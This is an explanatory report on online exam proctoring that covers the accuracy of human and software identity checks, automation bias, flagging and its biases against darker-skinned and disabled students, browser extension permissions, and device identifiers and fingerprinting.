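Professionals aren't necessarily better than untrained people at matching faces to photos. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photos with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos, and in a second test they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to experience or training. A vendor's assurance that its agents are trained is therefore weak evidence that they can match faces accurately. Their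 scores on a face-matching test would be more useful.

At that rate, the officers would let in 14 of 100 impostors. Software with the average error rate of face-api.js would let in about 10, and a good modern matcher practically none. The comparison is rough because the software figures come from random pairs of strangers.

The experiment closest to a webcam check is probably *Masked and elusive* (2026), in which people matched a video to a photo. They were right 74% of the time when both showed the whole face, and less often when a mask covered part of it.

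Impostors are also rare in exams, which makes them harder to spot. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only 10% were. An agent who has approved several hundred honest students in a row may miss an even larger share.

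### When the reviewer knows what the software decided

In principle, a reviewer could correct the software's mistakes and rely on it when it is right. Experiments suggest that people do both to some extent, but not very well.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants made a decision, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and decided again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its verdicts raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by copying the system every time. They overruled many of its correct verdicts, and when it was wrong, they often gave up a correct answer to agree with it. People followed the system more when they had less time, which matters if a queue of students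 is waiting for an exam to start.

People checking identities may do better with no software than with software that shows a wrong verdict. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people had more trouble overruling a wrong label than judging a pair of faces for themselves.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 volunteers difficult pairs of faces with labels. Volunteers accepted 25% of the mismatched pairs as matches when the label was "same person" and 17% when it was "different people". The label had the same effect whether they thought it came from a computer or another person. A second identity check therefore adds less than it seems to if the checker knows the first decision.

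### Illustration: reviewing 199 refusals

In the earlier example with 10,000 candidates, a good matcher refused 99 genuine candidates and all 100 impostors. Suppose an agent reviews these 199 cases, knowing that the software refused them. The closest figures are therefore those for pairs that Howard and colleagues labelled "different people". Volunteers accepted 66% of the genuine pairs with that label and 17% of the mismatched ones.

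The human agent would clear 99 × 0.66, or about 65, of the genuine candidates whom the software had wrongly refused, and leave 34 refused. But the agent would also let in 100 × 0.17, or 17, of the impostors whom the software had caught, which would create a new security problem.

Real agents may do better than these volunteers, who had no special training and saw deliberately hard pairs. A volunteer's "not sure" also counted as a refusal, whereas a live agent who is unsure can ask for another document. But the pairs that software refuses are likely to be hard for people too. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that people and software tend to make mistakes on the same faces.

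It isn't clear whether months of this work would make an agent more likely to trust the software or to overrule it. Burgess and colleagues worry that a reviewer will presume guilt because the software raised a flag. Howard and colleagues suspect that people instead get used to explaining away the software's refusals and start overruling them. Overruling seems more likely with poor software, once the agent has learned how often it is wrong.

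Small changes to the procedure can help. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, the software made no mistakes and only 10% of the pairs were mismatches. A bare verdict of "match" or "mismatch" pushed people towards answering "match", so they missed more impostors. A similarity score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold, had a much weaker effect. An institution can also have agents record their own judgement before they see the verdict. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining independent decisions by people and software gave better results than either alone.

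### Privacy costs and the case for each

In a live check, a stranger sees the candidate's ID and part of their home. In 2020 a student alleged that a ProctorU proctor started looking through private files during a bathroom break, according to Biometric Update's *Concerns about biometric online proctoring expressed by students*. A candidate who has given a proctor remote access can't easily guard against such snooping. Students also complained that exams started late.

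Vendors can reduce the risk. Proctorio describes background checks, confidentiality agreements and company-owned computers for its own proctors. Those protections don't cover proctors supplied by the institution or a contractor, who do most of Proctorio's live proctoring. Honorlock has started to replace the video room scan with a single phone photo of the desk and its immediate surroundings, according to North Dakota State University's *What to Know About Honorlock Proctoring This Fall*. Honorlock postponed the compulsory switch, so instructors could still use either method in autumn 2026, according to the University of Missouri System's *Honorlock Workspace Scan update Sept. 1* (2026).

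Automated checks can spare candidates from dealing with a stranger, but they usually create biometric data. The outside company that provides Instant ID may keep this data for its own fraud prevention, and acts as an independent data controller when it does. Under the *Proctortrack Privacy Policy* (2024) for the University of Toronto, Verificient makes an identity profile from the student's biometric data and keeps it for up to a year by default. Software also repeats its errors, so a student it can't recognise may have the same trouble in every exam, whereas a different human agent might let them in.

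Human checks also leave records, so the difference in data is smaller than it looks. Proctorio keeps a scrambled form of the ID number for up to twelve months for both Standard ID and Instant ID, to detect when the same card is used at more than one institution.

Burgess and colleagues consider human checks significantly fairer than automated ones, but they measured only the software's errors. People tend to be worse at matching faces of other ethnicities, so a human check can disadvantage some of the same students as the software. This is presumably why Burgess and colleagues want several reviewers from different backgrounds wherever an institution uses face recognition.

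The best reason to involve a human agent is that they can respond to a refusal by asking the candidate to move a lamp, accepting a different document or recognising that someone has changed their name. Good face-matching software compares faces more accurately than the average person, and fatigue doesn't affect it. It therefore seems sensible to let software compare the faces and have a person handle the refusals, provided that this person can take a new picture and the candidate doesn't lose exam time.

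An identity check can work without sending a face template off the student's computer. In one of Proctorio's options, the university supplies a photo from its records, and the student's computer compares it with the webcam picture and then discards the comparison data. No agent sees the room for this check.

In a small class, the instructor may be better at checking identity than software or a hired agent. Someone who has taught a student for a term can recognise them at a glance, without an ID or a template. Large online courses rarely have anyone who knows the students that well.

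## Recording and flagging during the exam

Once a student passes the identity check, proctoring software can record the webcam, microphone and screen until the exam ends. Few instructors have time to watch every student's recording, so the software flags moments that look unusual. Many flags have innocent causes, and researchers who tested such software found that it missed most of the cheating they knew about.

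### What the software records

Proctorio (2021) described its recordings in a letter to six US senators. If an institution turns on video, the webcam films the whole exam. The software marks moments when it finds two faces, or none, which may mean the student has left the room. It also marks head movements that may mean the student is reading something off the screen. The current product is similar and offers any combination of webcam, screen, audio and web traffic recording. Proctorio now also advertises tools to block AI assistance.

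The software's failure to detect a face is poor evidence that the student has left. Respondus warns that baseball caps, hands on the face, reflective glasses and backlighting can make its software less likely to find a face.

It is often unclear what gaze tracking involves. Proctorio told the senators that its software works out which way a face is looking, yet according to the University of Southern Indiana's *Misconceptions FAQ*, Proctorio does not track eye movements. Both can be true if the software estimates direction from the position of the head rather than the pupils. Either way, the software can't determine what the student saw. Someone who looks down may be reading hidden notes or working on scrap paper that the instructor allows.

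The microphone can also record the whole exam. According to the University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts*, Honorlock flags sound above a set level, a single voice, and phrases such as "Hey Siri" that start a voice assistant. It also transcribes speech and stores the text with the exam session, which could include a relative's phone call in the same room.

A screen recording captures everything on the student's screen, including private messages that pop up. Proctorio offers a narrower option that records only the web pages a student visits and their URLs.

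Some products analyse how a student uses the keyboard and mouse. Lecturers at the Australian National University could have Proctorio flag key presses and mouse movements, as Bergin (2022) explains in *Privacy Impact Assessment For Proctorio*. Proctorio also estimated students' locations from their IP addresses to find people who might be working together, so flatmates on the same course could look suspicious. YouTestMe flags unusual typing patterns, which an injured hand might also cause.

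The room scan shows more of a student's home than any other recording and may be the least useful. Proctorio can prompt students for a 360-degree view at intervals during the exam and join the video into a panorama. Staff who reviewed recordings for *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) complained that students moved the camera too fast to give a clear picture or left out the desk. Even a clear scan shows the room only at that moment. The University of Pittsburgh tells instructors in its *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* to disable both room scans and audio recording. In 2022, a federal court in Ohio ruled that one public university's scan of a student's bedroom was an unreasonable search.

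Cameras and microphones also pick up things that have nothing to do with the exam. Hutchinson and colleagues note that a recording can show a personal care attendant or an emotional support animal, which can lead to false accusations. Medicine, religious objects and family members may be visible too. Bergin rated the accidental recording of sensitive information as a moderate risk. The university limited who could watch the videos, which reduces the harm but doesn't keep the information out of the recording.

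Religious dress can affect the flags. Proctorio told the senators that anything covering much of the face could interfere with face detection. The company planned to train the next version of its software to recognise religious dress and masks, but expected that gaze detection might be less sensitive for people who wore them.

### How signals become flags

The simplest flags record an event, such as a second face in the picture or a lost internet connection. Others mark a departure from a norm. Proctorio, for example, can compare a student's scrolling, clicking or time taken with the group average. Because these flags depend on how classmates behave, the same conduct may be flagged in one class but not in another. In the default settings that Bergmans and colleagues used, an unusual exam duration counted as an abnormality, which could affect students who have extra time because of a disability.

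The software then combines these signals into a score. Proctorio's suspicion level runs from 0 to 100, and in 2021 a level of 60 or more counted as "high" by default. The level depended on the number of abnormalities and the weight the instructor gave to each type of behaviour. When Bergmans and colleagues gave more weight to sound, one student's level rose from 36 to 62 for the same recording.

Instructors can change the weight given to each behaviour after the exam. According to Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021), Proctorio calculates its measures for every image even if the instructor has switched a measure off, and recalculates the score when the settings change. Cal State Fullerton tells instructors that these settings change the weight of flags but do not stop data collection. Giving a behaviour less weight therefore does not give the student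 more privacy.

Proctorio argues that its customers decide what counts as suspicious. In *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide*, it says the suspicion level is zero unless an administrator changes it. In the 2021 experiment, however, the default profile gave every student a score above zero, so the default has apparently changed or varies between institutions. But Proctorio still designs the measures, and instructors may hesitate to adjust them. Temple advised its staff not to use custom settings until they understood the system.

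Respondus offers instructors three levels of sensitivity. "Strict" adds flags for partly hidden faces. "Relaxed" mostly checks that a person is somewhere in the picture, and Respondus recommends it for exams in which students may use notes or write on paper. Respondus reminds instructors that "Flags aren't cheating," and an instructor who forgets to change the level may get flags for behaviour that the exam allows.

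In one version of Honorlock, a live proctor can join the exam session after an alert. The Florida list rates a missing shirt as low risk, headphones or an incomplete room scan as medium risk, and leaving the camera's view as high risk.

### Testing the flags

Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, analysed the flags that Respondus Monitor gave 357 students at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. They took one exam from each of four large science and technology courses and classified students' skin tone from the photos taken at the start. These are the averages:

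| Skin tone | Students | Flags per exam | Exam time under a flag | Exam time with face detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 7.64% | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 3.33% | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 1.56% | 92% |

Most flags for students with darker skin were for being missing from the picture, which suggests the software had trouble finding their faces. Black students also had higher review priorities than white students. Sex made little difference by itself, but the software flagged women with darker skin 5.6 times as often as women with lighter skin.

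The researchers watched the 298 videos that were still available and found no significant differences between groups in apparent cheating, movement or noise. Students with darker or medium skin were more often lit from behind or the side, which may explain part of the gap. The exact ratios are uncertain because the groups were small, with only 24 women in the darker group. Respondus may also have improved its software since 2020.

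The researchers saw possible cheating in 12 of the videos. The software had rated eight of these sessions Low priority, two Medium and two High, so an instructor who watched only the Medium and High sessions would have missed two-thirds of the possible cheating cases. The ratings may still have been slightly informative, since a third of these cases were rated Medium or High, compared with 18% of all students.

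Bergmans and colleagues could measure missed cheating more directly because they knew who had cheated. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, they paid 30 computer science students to take a mock exam with Proctorio. They asked six to cheat using technical methods they chose themselves, five to act nervously, and the other 19 to behave normally. Six staff members who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings using the software's flags.

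At the default settings, no session reached a high suspicion level, and the two highest scores belonged to honest students. The reviewers caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. Even after adjusting the settings knowing who had cheated, Bergmans and colleagues could not get three of the six cheaters into the top 20% of scores.

The researchers concluded that Proctorio's ability to detect cheating was close to zero, which is a strong claim to base on six cheaters. Software that caught a third of such cheaters would still miss all six about 9% of the time. The cheaters also had unusual technical skill, could discuss their plans with each other, and had no grade at stake. A Proctorio spokesperson referred the technology news site Motherboard to three studies with larger and more varied samples, but Motherboard pointed out that none was a controlled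 experiment.

Newer research has looked at signs of AI use. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) grouped 52 students by how often they selected text, right-clicked or left the exam page. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026) used similar events to label 23 of 52 students as high-risk, then tried to predict those labels from the students' activity earlier in the course. The best model predicted the label correctly for 73.1% of students, while calling everyone low-risk would have been correct for 55.8%. But the labels were based on suspicious events, not proven cheating, so the result is little evidence of who cheated. Both studies used exams in a supervised room, and neither tested a commercial proctoring product. There still seems to be no controlled test of a major vendor's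 current software.

### What a flag is worth

When few students cheat, most flags can be false alarms, just as most refusals were mistakes in the earlier example of identity checks. Let p be the share of students who cheat, s the share of cheaters whom the software flags, and f the share of honest students whom it flags. The share of flagged students who cheated is then:

(p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

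Yoder-Himes and colleagues saw possible cheating in about 4% of videos. If 4% of 1,000 students cheat, and the software flags 60% of cheaters and 10% of honest students, it flags 24 cheaters and 96 honest students, so only 20% of the flagged students are cheaters. If 30% of the students cheat, the same software flags 180 cheaters and 70 honest students, so 72% of the flagged students are cheaters.

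It's hard to know which case is more realistic. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. These figures suggest that 4% may be too low, although they don't measure how many students cheat in any one exam. Even in the second case, more than a quarter of the flagged students would be innocent, so a flag alone could not justify a penalty.

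A reviewer can correct many false flags by watching the clip, for instance when a dog barks or a student closes their eyes to think. At Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, reviewers only report possible fraud, and an examination board investigates and decides. But reviewers can't see what happens off camera, and an ambiguous glance may stay ambiguous on replay. The Twente reviewers found watching whole recordings so boring that they switched to clicking on the highlights.

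Watching only the highlights is the standard procedure at another Dutch institution, according to Hogeschool Utrecht's *F.A.Q*. Reviewers who do this can't find cheating that the software missed. A later review also can't give back the time or concentration a student lost to warnings during the exam.

### Students with disabilities

Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, interviewed 16 US students who had official exam accommodations. One student used a screen magnifier and leaned towards the screen to see better. She was flagged for this so often that she reached the permitted limit, and her exam ended midway. When she explained, the live proctor replied that flagging her was the procedure. She later retook the exam with a more lenient proctor, who flagged her less often.

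Other students tried to suppress harmless behaviour. Some of them stim (make repeated movements or sounds), and one said that trying to keep still made her anxiety worse. Seven of the 16 said that monitoring harmed their focus. To avoid suspicion, one student explained on camera that they were fetching pain medication, which revealed health information that the exam didn't require. Another finished an exam in a wet diaper because she found no way to tell the proctor that she needed to change.

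Several students nonetheless accepted monitoring as necessary to prevent cheating, and one found it less invasive because the proctor wasn't visible. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common these experiences are, but they show that a student can be treated unfairly even when detection is accurate. Proctorio told the senators in 2021 that it had not identified a single case in which a disability affected accuracy, but software can correctly detect that a student leaned forward and still flag them for something they do because of poor eyesight.

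Proctorio advises institutions to adjust the settings for individual students or offer another form of exam. This works only if someone knows beforehand which behaviour to expect, so the student may have to disclose more about their disability. One student whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed got a simpler solution through the university's accessibility office, which let them take exams without video monitoring.

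### Does recording deter cheating?

Vendors can reply that the main purpose of proctoring is to deter cheating rather than catch it. Respondus describes Monitor as "foremost a deterrent", and Yoder-Himes and colleagues also think deterrence may be its best use. Recordings can also supply evidence. Monitor was never the main way of identifying cheating in the cases reported at Louisville, but its output supported the allegation in three of them.

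Some of the strongest evidence that proctoring deters cheating comes from exam scores. Topaz and Bahl describe a study in which Dendir and Maxwell followed 648 students in two online courses. After the courses introduced webcam proctoring, average scores were 18.6 percentage points lower in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography. Dendir and Maxwell attributed this to less cheating, but they compared different groups of students and acknowledged that the stress of being on camera could also have lowered scores.

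Other studies found smaller effects. Bergmans and colleagues cite an experiment by Hylton and colleagues in which students without webcam proctoring scored 3% higher than those with it. Hylton's team attributed the difference to anxiety among the proctored students. In a study by Vazquez and colleagues, unproctored students in an online course scored 5% higher than proctored students in the first exam and 0.8% higher in the second.

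In a meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues, which Topaz and Bahl also describe, people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on unproctored ability tests than on proctored ones. The analysis covered 49 studies with more than 100,000 people. The difference came mainly from tasks whose answers people could easily look up. Stress from supervision should lower scores on other tasks too, so this pattern suggests that supervision prevents some cheating, although the average effect was modest.

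All these studies predate capable chatbots, which probably give students more to gain from cheating. In spring 2026, the average in an economics class at Brown University fell from 95.7 on a take-home midterm to 48.8 on a final exam with in-person proctoring. Topaz and Bahl found almost no correlation between students' scores on the two exams. Widespread use of AI on the midterm would explain this, but so would a final that tested different skills, and nobody could tell from the scores which students had cheated, if any. An institution needs evidence about a particular student to accuse them of cheating, which is an argument for keeping a recording.

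Deterrence is a weaker argument for flags than for supervision, because the studies compare supervised exams with unsupervised ones and don't show that gaze analysis or suspicion scores add anything to the effect of being watched. Most of the Twente students believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating, even though it detected none of the six cheaters, and Bergmans and colleagues compared it to a placebo. Such an effect might fade as students learn how little the software catches. The researchers suggested having a person watch a small group live without recording it, which they expected to deter casual cheating just as well. They didn't test this, and there would be no recording to check if a student disputed the proctor's account.

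## Browser permissions and device identifiers

Proctoring software can record a screen or block a website only if the browser or operating system allows it. A browser extension has to list the access it requests, and anyone can read that list. It is harder to find out how the vendor uses this access and what the vendor learns about the student's computer.

### How an extension asks for access

Every extension contains a file called a manifest, in which the developer declares permissions. This is a shortened manifest for an invented proctoring extension:

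```
{
  "name": "Example Proctor",
  "permissions": ["tabs", "desktopCapture", "management"],
  "optional_permissions": ["clipboardWrite"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://exams.example.edu/*"]
}
```

The entries under "permissions" name browser functions. The host permissions list the websites where the extension may work. An asterisk stands for any text. This extension could read and change pages on one exam site. An entry covering all websites would let it do the same on the student's bank or email pages.

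Chrome warns the student about some permissions before installing an extension. The extension asks for optional permissions later, when it needs them. Google's *Declare permissions* recommends optional permissions where possible because they give users more control. The student must separately allow an extension to work in private windows.

The table shows the permissions that matter most in proctoring and the warnings Chrome displays. Google's *Permissions list* contains many more.

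| Permission | What it allows | Chrome's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tabs | See the address and title of each open page | "Read your browsing history" |
| All websites | Read and change any page the student opens | "Read and change all your data on all websites" |
| History | Read and change the stored record of past visits | "Read and change your browsing history on all signed-in devices" |
| Cookies | Read and change cookies on sites the extension can access | None of its own |
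| Clipboard | Read or replace copied material | "Read data you copy and paste" or "Modify data you copy and paste" |
| Desktop capture | Record the screen | "Capture content of your screen" |
| Management | See other extensions and switch them off | "Manage your apps, extensions, and themes" |
| Native messaging | Exchange messages with a program on the computer | "Communicate with cooperating native applications" |

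Chrome's permission warnings are only a rough guide to what an extension can access. The tabs permission triggers a warning about browsing history, although it covers only the pages currently open, not the browser's stored history. An extension could still build its own history by recording each page the student opens. Chrome shows no warning for permissions to read details of the processor, memory and display, which can help identify a particular computer.

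Native messaging may be the most powerful permission in the table, although its name sounds harmless. It lets the extension exchange messages with a program outside the browser. The browser's restrictions on the extension don't apply to that program, which can do whatever the operating system allows.

### Two audits of Chrome extensions

In *Examining the Examiners*, Balash, Kim and colleagues (2021) read the manifests of eight proctoring extensions. Proctorio's had the most permissions, with 22. Six of the eight extensions could capture the desktop, and three could run on all websites. Only ProctorU's could read the clipboard, and none had permission to read the stored browsing history.

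Counting permissions can be misleading, though. The extension from PSI Online, another vendor, requested only native messaging, so it seemed to have less access than Proctorio's. But its actual access depended on the program it communicated with, which a manifest doesn't describe.

Hutchinson and colleagues repeated the audit with data from 2024 and found the permissions largely unchanged. Tab control was the most commonly requested permission, and Proctortrack's extension requested the most permissions. Some extensions had added permissions since the first audit, and some in the new sample requested access to stored browsing history.

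More significantly, some vendors had left Chrome's store. ConductExam and ExamSoft offered only their own software, and a few other extensions were available only by private download. Vendors may have left both to escape the browser's limits and because their extensions often didn't work properly, as students' reviews suggest.

Proctoring software is harder to check from outside when it moves from a browser extension to a Windows program. Anyone can open an extension and read the permissions listed in its manifest, but a Windows program usually has no comparable list. Burgess and colleagues had to reverse-engineer exam programs to learn what the software did.

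Some products now combine a browser extension with a separate app. The store page for Proctorio's extension, *Secure Exam Proctor*, listed 5 million users in early 2026. Proctorio may also require its Companion app if the institution turns on certain security settings. In its privacy notice, Proctorio says that it continually monitors the applications and processes running on the device during an exam. An extension can't normally see other programs, so the app presumably makes this possible.

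### Having a permission and using it

Neither audit recorded what the extensions sent to their vendors, so the audits show only what the extensions could read. Most of the evidence about what they did read comes from the vendors.

On its blog, Proctorio explains each permission it requests. It uses access to all websites to monitor web traffic during the exam, and says it can't see pages visited before or after. It replaces the contents of the clipboard with its own text, but can't read what was there. The permission that Chrome describes as "Identify and eject storage devices" lets it list the drives plugged into the computer, but it doesn't eject them or open any files. Proctorio also points out that Google writes the permission warnings, which is fair because a developer who needs only part of a permission has to request all of it.

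However, a permission doesn't limit the vendor to one use. Proctorio says on its blog that it changes privacy settings to stop the browser from filling in passwords during an exam, but on its store page it says the reason is that its support chat needs certain cookies. Both may be true. A vendor could add a third use in an update, and Chrome wouldn't warn users because the extension would need no new permission.

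The store page also lists "Web history" among the data the extension handles, which seems to contradict the blog. The most likely explanation is that the category includes pages visited during the exam. Examity also says its extension can't view browser history or cached data. Such statements reassure students about their browsing before the exam, but don't rule out logging during it.

Proctorio says that access to all websites lets it run wherever the institution requires without requesting more permissions. Requesting this access at the start spares students extra prompts just before an exam, but the extension keeps the access for as long as it remains installed.

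### During the exam and outside it

Because an extension can remain in the browser for years after an exam that lasted a few hours, Balash and colleagues also looked at when extensions become active. An extension's manifest can contain address patterns, and the extension activates when the student opens a matching page. Honorlock's patterns included any address with "/courses/" followed by "/quizzes/", on any website.

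The researchers searched Google for each pattern in February 2021 and counted about 1.39 million matching pages. That total is too high because it counts one pattern, with 316,000 matches, twice, and other patterns overlap. Most of the pages probably belonged to ordinary university courses, but even there, a student could activate the extension by opening an unproctored practice quiz.

The University of Iowa's *Student privacy in virtual proctoring* is more reassuring about Honorlock. According to the page, the extension starts recording when the student begins the exam, shows a flashing red indicator while recording, and is "no longer active once the exam is submitted". The two accounts are compatible if the extension loads on a matching page but records only after an exam starts. The page refers to "our software", so Honorlock probably wrote at least part of it. An independent test of the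 extension's network traffic before and after an exam would show whether it sends data at those times.

The university also says that Honorlock doesn't detect other devices on the home network, install anything on them or intercept their communications. Honorlock therefore wouldn't see a flatmate's online banking during the exam.

Honorlock can still learn about a second device through "seed sites", which its privacy notice describes as websites it has designed to appear in search results for exam questions. If someone visits one on any device, Honorlock may record their IP address, device details and how they reached the site. Honorlock does not need to inspect the home network, because the device contacts Honorlock's website directly. Devices in one home usually share an IP address, so a visit from a flatmate's phone could look like a visit by the student.

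Proctorio's screen capture runs both during the exam and during exam review, when a student looks back at a completed exam. The extension's icon turns green whenever it is running. Students who don't want to rely on the icon can remove the extension after each exam, which Proctorio allows but calls unnecessary.

### What privacy policies disclose

Both research teams also counted the kinds of data that vendors disclose in their privacy policies.

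| Disclosed in the policy | 2021 audit, 25 policies | 2026 audit, 13 policies |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | 25 (100%) | 13 (100%) |
| Webcam access | 25 (100%) | 13 (100%) |
| Browser type | 21 (84%) | 12 (92%) |
| Sharing with third parties | 18 (72%) | 11 (85%) |
| Operating system | 13 (52%) | 8 (62%) |
| Photo ID | 24 (96%) | 7 (54%) |
| Biometric data | 20 (80%) | 5 (38%) |

Hutchinson and colleagues give the number of policies in the newer audit as 13 alongside their counts, but elsewhere write that they analysed the policies of 11 extensions. The correct number is probably 13, because a count of 13 can't come from 11 policies.

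The sharp fall in biometric data between the two audits doesn't show that vendors collect less of it. The audits covered different sets of vendors, and a vendor can change how it describes face matching without changing the software. A policy may also list data that a particular exam doesn't collect, because the institution chooses the settings.

Neither team had a category for serial numbers or network hardware addresses. These deserve separate attention because a student can't easily change them.

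### From cookies to serial numbers

A device identifier is a value that singles out one machine. A cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, is the easiest to remove because the user can delete it. An IP address changes when the student moves to another network, and some internet providers change it from time to time. A program can also create a random number when the student installs it. Uninstalling the program should remove that number if it deletes all the program's data.

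A network hardware address (MAC address) identifies the part of a computer that connects to Wi-Fi or a network cable. It normally stays the same until someone replaces that part, although many devices can show networks a random address instead. The manufacturer assigns a serial number, which usually lasts as long as the machine.

*Post-GDPR Threat Hunting on Android Phones* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "user-unresettable" for device identifiers that a user cannot change. It compares them with passwords, which a user can replace after a leak. Since version 10, Android has blocked ordinary apps from reading a phone's serial number and real Wi-Fi address, and developers are expected to use identifiers that the user can reset. These limits matter for proctoring when a student takes the exam on a phone or uses one as a second camera.

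The researchers tested this protection on 13 phone models from nine manufacturers and found 51 weaknesses that exposed lasting identifiers. Of the 300 apps they checked, 12 used such weaknesses. The study wasn't about proctoring apps, and manufacturers have had several years to fix the problems.

### Why vendors want device data

Exam programs read device data partly to detect a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Proctoring software running inside it could monitor only the simulated computer. Burgess and colleagues found that all four exam programs they examined read the name of the processor's manufacturer for this purpose. Examplify also read the processor's temperature. Electronic Blue Book read the manufacturers of the computer, disk, network adapter and BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine. Examplify and ILG Exam360 also read the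 list of cameras and microphones.

The manufacturer of a laptop or network adapter is much less revealing than a serial number or the adapter's address, since thousands of students may have a laptop from the same manufacturer. A program can check for a virtual machine on the student's computer and send the vendor only the result. Burgess and colleagues found that these checks provided weak security, which makes it harder to justify keeping the underlying data.

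A vendor might also want to know whether many candidates have used the same computer, which could mean that someone is taking exams for others. Or it might want to recognise a banned candidate who returns under another name. Both require an identifier that stays the same from one exam to the next.

A repeated device identifier is weak evidence of cheating by itself. Siblings share computers, students sell old laptops, and a university library may lend the same laptop to 40 people in a term. An institution that lends out computers should tell the vendor, or the students who can't afford their own may attract the most suspicion.

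### Which identifiers vendors name

Proctor360's *Privacy Policy* (2026) has the most explicit list of device data. During a session, the company may collect the device's MAC address, IP addresses, manufacturer and specifications, as well as its running programs and the network ports and servers it uses. Monitoring stops when the session ends. Proctor360 says it keeps the data for as long as exam integrity, security reviews, disputes and legal compliance require, but gives no fixed period.

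ExamSoft's *Product Privacy Policy* (2024), which covers Examplify, lists the IP address, a "device ID", and the device's make and model. It doesn't explain what the device ID is. If it is a random number created at installation, a student can probably get a new one by reinstalling the program, but reinstalling won't change an ID that comes from the hardware. An institution should ask which kind it is before signing a contract.

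Verificient's *Privacy Policy* (2024) mentions a list of background processes and the "system configuration", a term that could include almost anything about the machine. Honorlock's notice, dated September 2022, lists the type of device, screen size, operating system, browser, language, IP address and network type, followed by "related device information".

Meazure Learning, the company behind ProctorU and Examity, lists IP address, device location and browser type in its May 2026 privacy notice. The company may also share mobile device identifiers with advertising technology companies. The notice covers its websites as well as its exams, so this doesn't establish that advertisers receive data from exam sessions. But Meazure also says it uses cookies and similar technologies during testing, and a university could reasonably ask it to rule out advertising uses in the contract.

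Other vendors collect less data. ProctorExam's *Legal & Privacy* page lists only the browser, operating system and IP address as automatically collected data. An institution can also send candidate numbers instead of students' names and email addresses. This would protect students less if the vendor also recorded a MAC address, because the same address would appear beside each new number a student received.

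Proctorio says that it stores only part of the IP address in its server logs and doesn't use device fingerprinting there. But when a student consents to an identity check, Proctorio separately keeps their user ID, IP address and a description of their browser for five years as proof of consent.

### Illustration: one student in 60,000

Fingerprinting means recognising a device from a combination of ordinary traits, none of which is unique. The usual measure of how much a trait reveals is its information in bits. If a share p of machines has the trait, the information is:

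I = −log₂(p)

A trait that half of all machines have gives 1 bit of identifying information, and one that a quarter have gives 2 bits. Each further bit halves the number of machines that match. Singling out one machine among N takes about log₂(N) bits in total, or about 16 bits for a university with 60,000 students who each have one computer.

Suppose 1 student in 8 has a particular operating system version, 1 in 64 a particular laptop model, 1 in 16 a particular screen size, and 1 in 8 a particular browser language. These traits give 3, 6, 4 and 3 bits. If they are independent, the total is 16 bits and one machine in 65,536 has all four, so the university would have about 0.9 such machines on average.

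In practice, device traits overlap. If every laptop of that model has the same screen, the screen size adds no information once the model is known. The total then falls to 12 bits, and about 15 students at the university would match the description.

Even 16 independent bits don't guarantee a correct match. A student with this combination would share it with 0.9 others on average, and would have only about a 40% chance of being the sole match. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 23 bits. In a class of 200, about 8 bits would narrow the field to roughly one student.

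A fingerprint also changes when the student updates the browser or buys a new monitor. A serial number avoids these problems because it is unique and stays the same. A vendor that promises not to use fingerprinting may still collect serial numbers, which leave it little need for fingerprints.

### Linking exams at different institutions

During an exam, the vendor usually knows the student's name already. A device identifier reveals more when it connects records that would otherwise stay separate.

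Suppose a nursing student takes a university exam on her laptop. The proctoring software flags her exam, but the university dismisses the flag. Two years later she takes a licensing exam on the same laptop under her married name, with a new email address and candidate number. If the same vendor supervised both exams and stored the laptop's serial number each time, it could join the two records, and the licensing board might learn of the dismissed flag.

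Limiting collection to the exam session, as Proctor360 does, would not prevent records from different sessions from being matched, because the identifier needs to appear only once in each session.

None of the vendors discussed here says it links exams at different institutions by device. Proctor360 comes closest, since it may pool device and network data from many sessions to detect malicious software and prevent fraud. It first removes names or replaces them with codes, and calls this aggregated analysis.

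Proctorio links institutions through ID cards. After some identity checks, it keeps a keyed hash of the ID number, which is a code calculated from the number with a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so Proctorio can detect a repeated ID without needing the number itself. When a code matches across two institutions, Proctorio notifies both, and they decide whether anything improper happened.

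A vendor could process serial numbers in the same way. Hashing would limit the damage from a leak, but the vendor could still link exams taken on the same laptop, because the code is designed to identify repeats. If each institution held its own key, the same laptop would produce a different code at each one. A university could still notice that 30 of its candidates had used the same machine, but the vendor couldn't compare codes to find out whether that machine had also been used for a licensing board's exam.

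A vendor may not need a lasting identifier for technical support. Proctorio's diagnostics, which are off unless the student turns them on, use a random number that exists only during the session.

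## Background services with system privileges

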